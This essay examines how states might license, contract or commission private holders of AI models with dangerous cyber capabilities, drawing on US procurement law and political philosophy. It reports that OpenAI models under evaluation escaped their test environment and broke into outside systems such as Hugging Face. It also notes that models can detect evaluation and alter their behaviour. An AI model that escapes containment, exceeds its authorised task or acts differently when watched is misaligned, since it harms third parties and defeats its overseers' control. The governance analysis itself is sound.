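# Authorising, contracting and holding to account private holders of dangerous AI capabilities

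## Private holders of dangerous AI capabilities and the forms of authority

A dangerous AI capability is an AI system's ability to cause serious harm or greatly help someone cause it. Breaking into computer networks is the best-documented example, and helping to make a biological weapon would be another. Private companies built the systems that have these abilities, and governments now have to decide whether a private party may hold such a system, what the party may do with it, and whether the party may ever use it against other people on the state's behalf. Authorisation means any permission to hold or use such a capability, whoever grants it.

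A security firm might want a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Its first job is to test the network of a client that has hired it to find weaknesses. Some months later, the firm wants to use the same model to disable a server abroad from which a criminal group has been attacking that client. The two jobs require very different permissions, although much of the technical work is the same, since both involve finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and taking control of a machine.

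### How companies came to hold the capability

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws the software's makers did not yet know about. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to a small number of critical-infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objected that this restraint had depended on the company's goodwill, because no regulator could have required it and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

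A company can come to hold dangerous AI capabilities without setting out to build a weapon. OpenAI first warned about its Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing advances in agentic coding (writing and running software over many steps with little supervision) and in cybersecurity. *The AI Security Landscape*, a statement from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as general-purpose models whose cyber abilities follow a long-standing trend.

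Figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, partly support this. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using data from METR, a research non-profit, it derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The similar rates suggest a common cause, though they do not rule out training aimed at security work. The Forum's further claim, that nothing unexpected happened, is harder to accept. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the earlier trend, and it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

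A state can ban a product sold for breaking into computers, but it has a much harder time distinguishing that product from a coding assistant, because each improvement in the assistant may also make it better at breaking into them.

### What the tests have found

AISI's best-known test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has four subnets and about 20 hosts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model starts with a foothold in the network, nobody defends the network, and the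 model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to this change of version, because an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger April one shared a name. An approval that identifies a model only by its name may therefore come to cover a version considerably more capable than the one the approving body examined.

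On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In one expert-led assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser, so that opening a file was enough to let it run commands on the underlying machine.

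OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided that its model had crossed it. But the decision brought delay and stricter safeguards, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, also found a large gain over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on Irregular's "Hard" challenges, which use real software and hardware, rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class, so "Critical" does not mean that a model can break into anything.

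The newest result, dated 1 December 2026, comes from a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*; GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not expected any public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

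Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes weaknesses in the test. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without the hacking this should have required. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Its network was also fully on-premises, with no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

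AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The result is relevant to the security firm, even though members of the public get the model with safeguards on. The firm wants access because the ordinary version refuses much of its work, and the more of those refusals the developer lifts, the closer the firm comes to holding what AISI tested.

### Holding, using, and using against others for a state

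The holder of a capability controls the system, and the user directs it at a task. When the security firm reaches a model through a developer's servers, the firm is the user and the developer is the holder, because the developer can watch the traffic, change the model or close the account. States are often users too. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the UK government describes work on applying frontier models to its own cyber defence. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to let their AI models run on classified systems.

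The roles merge if the firm downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published. The firm then controls its own copy, can strip out the safeguards, and owes the developer no explanation. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Haigh cites an AISI estimate that open models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expects them to reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A scheme that regulates users through the developers who serve them may therefore work for only a short time at any given level of ability.

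A private holder of a dangerous AI capability can cause harm before it supplies that capability to any customer. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody had directed the models at those companies. OpenAI was both the holder and the user, and it was using the models only to test them. A body that asks only whom a developer will serve, and for what purpose, would have missed this risk.

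Uses of these capabilities differ in whether the people targeted have consented. On the first job, the client owns the network and has agreed to the intrusion, although the testers may still come across staff email or customers' records, so the client's agreement does not settle every question. On the second job, the people targeted have not consented, so the task is a coercive function, meaning one that imposes force, detention, search, surveillance or damage on people without their consent. Coercion begins well before the server goes down, because if the firm quietly enters the machine and spends a week copying the group's messages, it is already conducting a search.

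Similarly, in American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, or to damage one intentionally by sending it code. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, and a presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 appears to rely on that exception to involve private companies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that no court has squarely decided whether the exception protects those companies. The client cannot authorise the firm it hires to break into the criminals' server, because the client has no right to break in itself.

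### Licence, access grant, contract and commission

Authorisation takes four forms, and they differ in who stands behind the permission and who can take it away.

| Form | Who grants it | What it permits | Who can revoke it | To whom the private party answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A state, usually through a regulator | Holding a capability, or doing something with it, that the law otherwise forbids | The state, on the grounds its law lays down | The regulator and the courts |
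| Access grant | The developer | Use of abilities that the developer withholds from the public | The developer | The developer, under its terms of use |
| Contract | A buyer, either a private client or a state agency | Agreed work for payment, no wider than the buyer's own legal powers | The buyer, under the termination clause | The buyer, and a court if the two fall out |
| Commission | A state | Force or intrusion against others, on the state's behalf or under its protection | The state that issued it | The issuing state; other states need not recognise it |

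A single job usually needs more than one of these forms of authority. To test its client's network, the firm needs a contract with the client and, if the model's stronger abilities are closed to the public, an access grant from the developer. OpenAI, for instance, at first reserved advanced cyber work with Astra for a group of testers, with its Daybreak programme to follow. The firm would also need a licence in a country that required one.

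The firm needs a commission to disable the server abroad. It will probably also have a contract with the commissioning agency to settle payment and procedure, and it needs access to the model through the developer. None of these permissions replaces another. The developer can close the firm's account while the commission is still valid, leaving the firm without its tool. If the state withdraws the commission, the firm still has the model, but its next entry into the server is an ordinary crime. The country where the server is located may treat every entry as a crime, even under a valid commission, because a commission from Washington does not change that country's law.

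Revocation is also less effective for some holders than the table suggests. If a regulator cancels the licence for a downloaded model, keeping the model becomes unlawful, but the copies remain until someone finds and deletes them.

### Accountability and legitimacy

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, breaks this relation into three conditions. The forum must be able to see what the actor did (information), require it to justify itself (debate) and impose consequences if the answer is poor (judgment).

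Rost finds all three in the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI. Makers submit evidence before sale, a public database collects reports of harm, advisory committees question the material they are given, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw its approval. Rost contrasts this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, and no set procedure requires the developer or the jurisdiction to answer for its errors. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, but the same questions can easily be applied to other cases.

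The security firm's two jobs show that accountability is always to somebody in particular. On the first job, the client can read the logs, ask why the testers crashed a payroll system, and refuse to pay. On the second, the commissioning agency can do the equivalent. The company that owns the data centre abroad can do none of this, even if the firm knocked out forty other customers' websites along with the criminals' server. Its own courts might hear a claim, but only if it learned whom to sue. A reviewer who is told that such an operation is "accountable", but not to which forum, learns very little.

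A forum also has to understand the information it receives. Rost argues that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system independently, and that this requirement becomes harder to meet as the system's abilities outgrow the overseer's. If an agency receives every log of a 15-hour autonomous intrusion but employs nobody who can reconstruct why the model chose one machine over another, it cannot properly evaluate what the model did.

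Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise power over others. Rost adopts a demanding view from political theory, on which decisions are legitimate when they rest on reasons that the people they bind can examine and could reasonably accept. Legality does not guarantee this. The firm's second job might comply fully with American law, but the foreign data-centre owner, who had rented out a machine in good faith, would have had no part in making the rule and no hearing before the machine was taken offline. Conversely, a firm that entered a server without authorisation in order to halt an attack on a hospital would break the law, but many people would defend it on moral grounds.

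Perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that an actor has the right to its power, is different from having that right. A state can win it by success, by secrecy or by choosing unpopular targets. Few voters will object to a state ruining an extortion gang, and even fewer will hear about the forty websites. Policy writing often mixes the two meanings of "legitimacy". Just Security's article on AI-cyber operations recommends safeguards so that the United States "gains the legitimacy" it will need for long-term engagement, and there the word seems closer to public acceptance than to right.

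Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a harder case, because the company used its power with evident care. Declining to sell something is an ordinary property right that needs nobody's permission, and this is a good reply to critics when the refusal leaves everyone else as they were. Here, however, the choice of recipients determined which operators could search their systems for flaws first, and those left out bore the added risk with no means of contesting it. One can consistently think that Anthropic chose well and that it should not have been the only one choosing. A public licence, granted under a law that the affected people could vote to change, would partly repair this for those inside the licensing state, but would not help the owner of a data centre abroad.

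## Deciding whether a coercive task may be delegated

Before a state chooses between a licence, a contract and a commission for the security firm's second job, disabling the server abroad, it must decide whether a private party may do such work at all. The test in American law is whether the work is an inherently governmental function, a task so tied to the public interest that only government personnel may perform it. Officials developed the test for ordinary purchasing, and it leaves more cyber cases undecided than its wording suggests.

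### How American rules identify work for officials alone

The definition of an inherently governmental function comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act. According to an article on JD Supra, Congress mainly wanted to identify the functions that are not inherently governmental, so every agency had to list and sort its activities. The core of the definition is nearly circular, since it reserves for officials the work that requires officials. The Act's elaboration is more useful because it covers work that requires discretion in applying government authority or value judgements in making the government's decisions. One of its examples is executing the law so as to "significantly affect the life, liberty, or property of private persons". The definition normally excludes gathering information for officials, advising them, and routine internal services such as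 guarding a building.

Congress later asked for a single consistent definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* recounts. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), which sets purchasing policy in the White House budget office, responded with Policy Letter 11-01, published in the Federal Register in September 2011. OFPP kept the FAIR Act's definition and added two tests. Only officials may perform a function that meets either test.

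The nature-of-the-function test covers any exercise of the sovereign powers of the United States. OFPP's examples are arresting a person, sentencing a convict to prison and representing the country in an intergovernmental body. The test applies regardless of how much discretion the task involves, so an agency cannot make the task delegable by supervising a contractor closely.

For other work, agencies apply the exercise-of-discretion test. A contractor may not make a choice that commits the government to one course of action among several, unless existing rules or orders limit the range of acceptable decisions and subject the contractor to meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval where necessary. A contractor may draw up options, or carry out a course that an official has chosen, provided the official can override the contractor's actions. A contractor with no formal power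 to decide can still fail the test if its involvement is so extensive, or its product so close to the final decision, that the official has no real decision left to make.

OFPP also told agencies to consider whether time pressure or the operating environment would stop them from controlling the contractor. Its example is security work in a volatile place, which may be inherently governmental if the responsible official cannot foresee what the guards will face and so cannot specify how they may act. The server operation has the same problem, because neither the firm nor the agency will know everything the machine is running until someone has gained access to it.

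The policy letter also gives examples. Only officials may engage in combat, directly conduct criminal investigations, or direct and control intelligence operations, so an American official must make an arrest. Contractors may detain and transport prisoners under closer supervision.

OFPP recommends sorting work task by task, because a single function can include different kinds of tasks. When an agency chooses a supplier, for example, an official must award the contract, a contractor may draft the technical evaluation under close supervision, and anyone may check that the documents are in the file. An agency could divide the server operation in the same way, with officials choosing the target and approving the shutdown while the firm finds the flaw and writes the exploit.

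OFPP wrote that the letter creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government and no basis for challenging an agency's decision. If an agency let the firm choose its own targets, the owner of the data centre abroad could not rely on the letter in court.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, contains the same prohibition. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) first added a version of it. The government is now rewriting the whole FAR, and nearly all agencies already follow interim texts. The interim Part 7, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps subpart 7.5 and its ban on using contracts for inherently governmental functions. It lists twenty examples, including the command of military forces and the control of intelligence operations. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not include combat as a separate entry, though OFPP's letter does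 name combat. Before work is contracted out, the agency head or a designated official must state in writing that none of it is inherently governmental.

A rule proposed in June 2026 would move the text of FAR subpart 7.5 to Part 37, which deals with service contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). By late September the government had proposed eight of the twelve rules that will make up the new FAR and had given no date for final versions, according to Wiley's later *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). An official who cites subpart 7.5 should therefore check that the number is still current.

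A larger problem is that subpart 7.5 applies only to contracts for services, and OFPP's letter also addresses procurement. A commission that lets a company enter a foreign server without payment from any agency does not look like a contract for services. On that reading, the ban would apply to a firm that the government pays and supervises, but might not apply to one that acts under a commission at its client's expense and with less supervision. An agency is still free to apply OFPP's tests to a commission, and the reasons for them are at least as strong there.

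### Combat and military cyber operations

OFPP mistakenly addressed its letter only to civilian agencies, and a correction in the Federal Register of 13 February 2012 extended it to defence. The Defense Department's own regulation on contractor personnel, reproduced by FindLaw, bars private firms from inherently governmental work. In *DoDI 3020.41* (2024), the department deals separately with that bar and with other functions that it exempts from private performance.

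The question of what counts as combat arose in practice when the US Defense Department hired armed guards in Iraq. The Comptroller General, who rules on challenges to federal contracts, considered whether the Army was in effect buying a private armed force and found that it was not. According to a rule published in the Federal Register on 31 March 2008, the decision relied partly on the department's ban on contractors taking part in direct combat or offensive operations. In the Federal Register of 28 February 2008, the government told critics that it did not contract out combat and that protecting people and property was not inherently governmental.

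That distinction was already in doubt, because guards from the company Blackwater had killed 17 civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square five months earlier. OFPP's 2011 letter reserves security work for officials when the responsible official sees significant potential for it to turn into combat. Whether security work may be delegated now depends on that official's forecast as well as on the guards' job description.

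The Department of Defense's *DoDD 8140.01* leaves the mix of military, civilian and contracted staff for cyber work to an older instruction, 1100.22. That instruction classifies combat as inherently governmental when the mission includes the planned use of destructive capabilities, and it lists offensive cyber operations that use them as an example. A company could therefore build and maintain the tools for a military cyber attack, but it could not carry out a destructive one.

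The meaning of "destructive" is open to dispute. Overwriting a server's disks surely qualifies, but changing its passwords so that the gang cannot log in may not. The instruction also covers only the Defense Department, so Justice Department officials who wanted the same server offline would have to use OFPP's general tests.

### The constitutional limit and the Israeli prison case

The United States Constitution also limits delegation to private parties, but only loosely. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and the miners set hours and wages for competitors who had not agreed to them. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers'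 Research* (2025), where a private company calculated the size of a telecommunications fund but the regulator kept the final decision.

American courts therefore allow private parties a large role as long as a public body has real authority over them. These cases concern the power to make rules for others and give little guidance on a single intrusion into a foreign computer. The Congressional Research Service adds that even if a court found a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive might still be able to contract it out.

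The Israeli Supreme Court went much further in November 2009, in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance*. Israel's parliament had authorised one privately managed prison. The law would have let the company's staff search inmates, use reasonable force and order short periods of isolation, while the state kept extensive powers of supervision. The Court struck the law down by eight votes to one, before the prison had received any inmates.

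President Dorit Beinisch, writing the leading opinion, reasoned that imprisonment by a for-profit company violates liberty more gravely than the same imprisonment by the state, because the inmate is subject to people who serve a private interest. She also found that it injures inmates' dignity by making them a means of profit. She concluded that the hope of saving public funds could not justify either harm. The judges did not find that conditions would be worse than in a public prison. Justice Edmond Levy dissented, preferring to see first how the prison worked in practice.

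The ruling rests on Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty, so it binds no other country. It is also strongest where a company has continuous power over a person's body and daily life, and a few hours of downtime for a data centre involve nothing close to that. Still, it conflicts directly with OFPP's decision to list prisoner detention as work that contractors may do. The Israeli judges thought that part of the wrong remained even under careful public supervision. American procurement rules do not identify that part, but several philosophers have tried to explain it.

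### The monopoly of force

Opponents of private cyber operations often start from the state's monopoly on force. Devin Lynch, a former official in the White House cyber office, argues in an essay for Aspen Digital that private retaliation would fracture that monopoly. The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Weber added that other bodies and individuals may use force only as far as the state permits, because people regard the state as the sole source of the right to use it.

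A commission is consistent with Weber's description. A firm that enters a server with Washington's permission treats Washington as the source of its right to do so, rather than defying it as an unauthorised firm would. The intrusion may threaten the monopoly of the country where the server is located, but it would do so equally if an American official carried it out. In any case, Weber was describing how states work, which does not settle how they should divide that work between officials and firms.

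Lynch has other objections that do not depend on Weber. Private operators are outside a clear chain of command, and technical evidence often shows only who the attacker probably is. Adversaries may strike back at bystanders, and it is unclear who would answer for a counterstrike that hit the wrong system. These objections are serious, but they concern consequences and control, so a well-designed scheme might meet them. The claim that private coercion is wrong even when it goes well needs a different argument.

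### Dorfman and Harel: acts that only officials can perform for the state

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two Israeli legal philosophers, offer one in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013). It has four premises:

1. Some acts achieve their purpose only if the state performs them. Prison is a punishment because it expresses the community's condemnation, and a neighbour who locked a thief in his cellar for the same number of years would merely have kidnapped him.
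2. An act is the state's own only if the person who carries it out defers to the state's judgement of the public interest. Acting on a sincere private view of what the public needs is not enough.
3. Such deference requires a continuing practice in which politicians and those who carry out their decisions form a common view, with the politicians free to intervene at any point.
4. A private contractor stands outside this practice. It owes the state what the contract specifies, and beyond that it follows its own judgement.

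If the premises hold, a state that hires a company to punish an inmate is not itself punishing him. Even though he is in a cell, his confinement does not count as the state's act. This would explain why the Israeli judges did not need evidence about conditions in the new prison.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. An agency could place an official in the firm's operations room with power to redirect or stop the work at any moment, and the firm's staff could follow her more faithfully than many soldiers follow their ministers. Dorfman and Harel can reply that such a firm has joined the practice and become effectively public, since membership does not depend on who pays the salaries. The reply is consistent, but it allows a company to do the work, provided that officials can redirect it continually, including in ways that the contract did not foresee and that cost the company money.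 The argument then no longer rules out companies in principle, though few would sign such a contract.

It is also unclear whether the first premise, whose main examples are punishment and war, covers disabling a server. Doing so to stop an attack in progress resembles pushing a burglar out of the house, which anyone may do, while doing so a month later to retaliate against the gang looks more like punishment. An agency that takes Dorfman and Harel's argument seriously should therefore be most reluctant to delegate an operation when its purpose is to punish.

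### Cordelli: ruling in the name of all

In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli builds on Kant to argue that, without a state, people who disagree about their rights can act only on their own judgement, and the stronger impose theirs on the weaker. Even a wise neighbour who settled everybody's boundaries fairly would be imposing her private will on the others. A state ends this condition only if its decision-makers act in the name of all, which requires a valid mandate and procedures that connect their decisions to the citizens as a body.

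Cordelli's next premise is that nobody can apply a law mechanically. Whoever carries it out must fill gaps and decide which cases come first, and so shapes much of the law that people live under. A company makes these choices as a private agent, which puts the people affected back under the kind of private judgement that the state exists to replace. Good results do not answer this objection, because it is about who has power over whom.

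Cordelli argues that even an elected legislature has only limited power to authorise a company to decide in the citizens' name. A vote can assign the company a task, but it cannot turn a judgement the company forms for its own reasons into a public one. A legislature that hands over enough of these judgements also weakens the institutions that made its authorisation valid. This argument is strong against wholesale privatisation but weaker against a single permission with narrow, published limits, which leaves the company little to decide for itself. Cordelli also recognises that civil servants can rule by private judgement, and she wants to reform public administration as well as limit contracting.

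Cordelli's argument is somewhat weaker when the coercion happens abroad. A foreign data-centre owner is not among the "all" in whose name Washington acts, so an American official who disables his machine subjects him to an alien will just as a company would. He objects to the operation itself, whoever carries it out. Cordelli's complaint belongs instead to American citizens, because a company is deciding what happens in their name and at their risk.

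### Pattison: judging delegation by its results

On the instrumental view, coercion is justified by what it protects, and the institutions that use it are means to that end. A state should therefore choose whichever agent does the job best, counting public control and respect for rights among the results. Delegation is right if outcomes, control and the protection of rights are no worse than under the best available public alternative.

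James Pattison, a political theorist, has applied reasoning of this kind to war. In *The Legitimacy of the Military, Private Military and Security Companies, and Just War Theory* (2012), he defends what he calls a moderate instrumentalist approach and compares private companies, a conscript army and an all-volunteer army. He judges the volunteer army the most legitimate, despite some notable problems. In *The Morality of Private War* (2014), he separates problems that better regulation could fix from deeper ones that would remain. He concludes that states should prefer public force, though he accepts that private force is permissible on rare occasions.

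Pattison's conclusion matters because this approach is the most favourable to private companies, and they still mostly fail its test for war. The result might be different for cyber operations. Lynch, who opposes private retaliation, accepts that the private sector owns most American digital infrastructure and employs much of the best technical talent, so companies could add more effectiveness in cyber operations than hired soldiers do in war. A cyber operation is also easier to halt than a battle, at least when someone is monitoring it.

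The results of delegation are hard to know because operations are secret, the firm reports on its own success, and those it harms may never learn why their websites went down. An agency could easily persuade itself that delegation was working if nobody was counting the failures. An instrumentalist can answer by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to delegate, so that officials do the work until there is evidence that a company would do it no worse. That is a sensible rule for a new field, but it does not fully answer the Israeli judges, who thought the inmates would be wronged even in a well-run private prison. A consistent instrumentalist has to say that the inmates would not be wronged if control and treatment really were equal.

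### When the firm hands the work to an AI agent

All three arguments assume that people make the choices, but the security firm may leave many of them to a model. Unlike a scanner that runs a fixed list of checks, an AI agent with a general goal decides a great deal, as the Astra models did over many hours in AISI's hardened range. If an agency authorises a firm to act and the firm gives the task to such an agent, discretion passes from the agency to the firm and then to the model. The firm can keep its promise to stay within limits only to the extent that it can control the model, and a developer can lose that control even in a test, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

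An official who lets a model select which of twenty machines to enter has delegated that decision, because no person has made it. The objection that nobody delegates to a tool, just as a general does not delegate to a missile, holds when the person using the model has already settled what it will do. Calling the model a tool may help to decide who should pay for the damage, but it does not mean that an official has judged which machines to enter.

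American procurement rules restrict contractors, so they do not stop a federal employee from launching the same agent against the same server. But OFPP said its policy was meant to ensure that government action results from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". An official who starts a 15-hour run and reads the summary the next morning has not made most of those judgements. Agencies would do better to apply the discretion test to the agent itself and ask whether an official has set the range of acceptable actions and can step in before the agent leaves it.

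Autonomous agents also make it harder to divide the work task by task. OFPP's method relies on pauses between tasks when an official can take over, but an autonomous agent may move from reconnaissance to intrusion to damage without stopping. An agency has to build in those pauses, for instance by making the agent stop before it enters a new network or deletes anything.

For Dorfman and Harel, whether the act is the state's depends on how much the official directs. If she has chosen the server, the method and the moment, the model carries out her judgement and the act can still be the state's. If the model makes a choice that she did not foresee and could not interrupt, nobody defers to the state's view at that point, whether the agent runs in a ministry or in a company. Using a company adds a further fault, because the people overseeing the model also stand outside public practice. Some private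 judgement enters even in a ministry, since the developer's decisions in training shape how the model fills the gaps in its orders.

Cordelli's argument applies to the public official almost as strongly as to the company. The official's mandate lets her decide, but it does not necessarily let her pass the decision to something that holds no office and cannot answer to citizens. In routine matters, a model that applies one published rule the same way every time is arguably less arbitrary than many tired officials. But Cordelli is concerned with cases that the rule does not settle, where the model falls back on dispositions that no citizen authorised.

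An instrumentalist would compare the official's agent with the company's and with human operators, and would use whichever did best. A state can force a company to disclose secret methods, but recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve this, but concedes that the six cases compared cannot separate the effect of a system's abilities from that of weak institutions. If Rost's argument about access is right, moving the agent from the firm to a ministry makes the human operator easier to hold to account but leaves everyone as uncertain about the model as before.

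### Applying the tests to four tasks

**Scanning a consenting client.** Because the client has consented, the firm exercises no state power and the state delegates nothing. The tests for inherently governmental work therefore do not apply, even if the client is a public agency buying an ordinary security check. The arguments against private coercion are also weak here. But the consent covers only the client's own systems. If an AI agent follows a trusted connection into a supplier's network, it has begun an unauthorised intrusion. The firm should block that route with technical controls rather than rely on an instruction to the model.

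American rules divide covert surveillance abroad into work that contractors may do and work reserved for officials. Gathering information for officials is not normally inherently governmental, but directing and controlling an intelligence operation is. A contractor may therefore run the collection tools if officials decide whom to watch and for how long. If the purpose is a criminal prosecution, the contractor may do less, even though it would be copying the same messages, because the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) also lists the direct conduct of criminal investigations as inherently governmental.

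Dorfman and Harel's argument may not apply to surveillance, since private detectives watch people without claiming to act for the state. Cordelli's concern is stronger, because whoever chooses whose messages to read has power over those people, even if some of them are foreigners whom no official represents either. On the instrumental view, the main obstacle is secrecy. Targets seldom learn of the surveillance and so cannot complain, which leaves the agency dependent on the firm's account of its own restraint. A defensible delegation would let the firm operate the tools against named targets and require an official's approval for each new one. An AI agent that moved from a suspect to his contacts without that approval would be making a decision that must stay with officials.

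**Disabling a server.** Taking the gang's machine offline affects private property and may take down other customers' websites, so under the FAIR Act's definition officials must make the decision. If the Defense Department runs a destructive operation, its own instruction also bars the firm from carrying it out. The law is less settled for civilian agencies. A firm might lawfully carry out a shutdown that an official has approved in detail and can halt, unless a court or the agency regards breaking into someone's machine under legal authority as a sovereign power like arrest. The presidential memorandum of August 2026 also excludes operations with "Critical Outcomes", a class of grave effects.

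None of the philosophical arguments rules out every such operation. Dorfman and Harel leave more room for delegating the task of stopping an attack than for delegating the punishment of the attackers. Cordelli's objection weakens as the official's instructions become more specific, and an instrumentalist can compare the private operation with a real public alternative. Lynch points to the operations against the criminal networks Emotet, Hive and LockBit, in which public agencies from several countries dismantled the infrastructure with the help of private experts. Where that model is available, the firm has to show why it should carry out the operation itself. At the least, the official who approves a server shutdown should know beforehand what else runs on the server, and should be able to stop the shutdown while it is under way. If the agency has nobody who can do this, OFPP's guidance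 points to keeping the work in government hands.

**Choosing a human target.** No company should have this power. OFPP's list includes combat and the command of military forces, and deciding whom the state will kill is about as clear a use of sovereign power as there can be. Dorfman and Harel treat war as a central case, and under Cordelli's argument a private judgement about who dies is the worst form of the subjection she describes. Pattison's rare exceptions for private force give little support for delegating this task, because they concern emergencies in which public forces are inadequate, and a state able to commission a company to select targets can have its own officers select them.

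Delegation is harder to judge when a military officer uses an AI agent to choose targets. Procurement law is satisfied because no contractor makes the final decision, and the officer may approve every name. But if the system proposes forty names in an hour, she has only ninety seconds for each, and if she also has no independent way to check the evidence, her approval adds very little. OFPP's warning about a product so close to the final decision that it pre-empts the official was written about contractors' reports, but it fits this case well. An officer who could not have reached the judgement without the system, and has no time to question it, has delegated the choice of target even though her name is on the order.

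## Licensing the possession of a dangerous capability

Reserving the decision to attack for officials leaves open who may hold the model. The security firm could do serious damage with its own copy without a commission from any state, and so could the developer that trained the model. The law usually deals with this kind of problem by requiring a licence to possess. American law has long required one for dangerous pathogens and nuclear material, and the pathogen rules cover nearly every stage that a licence for AI would need.

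### How the United States licenses dangerous pathogens

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress gave the program its present form in 2002, after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people the previous autumn.

A laboratory must register if it holds anything on a published list of germs and toxins, however harmless its plans. The list includes the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, and ricin above a set amount. Officials must review the list at least every two years. A hospital that finds a listed germ in a patient's sample is exempt if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the sample or passes it to a registered laboratory.

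The institution, not the individual scientist, applies for the certificate. It names a responsible official with the authority to make staff comply, and it lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The certificate lasts three years at most and covers only what it lists, so moving a freezer to an unlisted room requires an amendment.

The FBI then carries out a security risk assessment of each person who will have access. It checks for statutory grounds for exclusion, such as a felony conviction, unlawful drug use or suspected involvement in terrorism. Passing means only that none of these grounds applies. The FBI later concluded that an Army scientist who worked with anthrax had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, so checking outsiders was not enough. Institutions that hold the most dangerous agents must now also judge each person's suitability before granting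 access, and monitor them afterwards.

The laboratory itself must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, rehearse them every year, keep an inventory, and get approval before sending a listed agent to another laboratory. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. If the institution discovers a theft, loss or release, it must notify the government immediately and file a written report within seven days, even if the missing material has since been found.

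The government can suspend or revoke a registration, and the laboratory must then stop its work and secure, transfer or destroy its stock. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal in writing. Civil fines for an institution can reach $500,000 before adjustment for inflation, and knowingly possessing the stock without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

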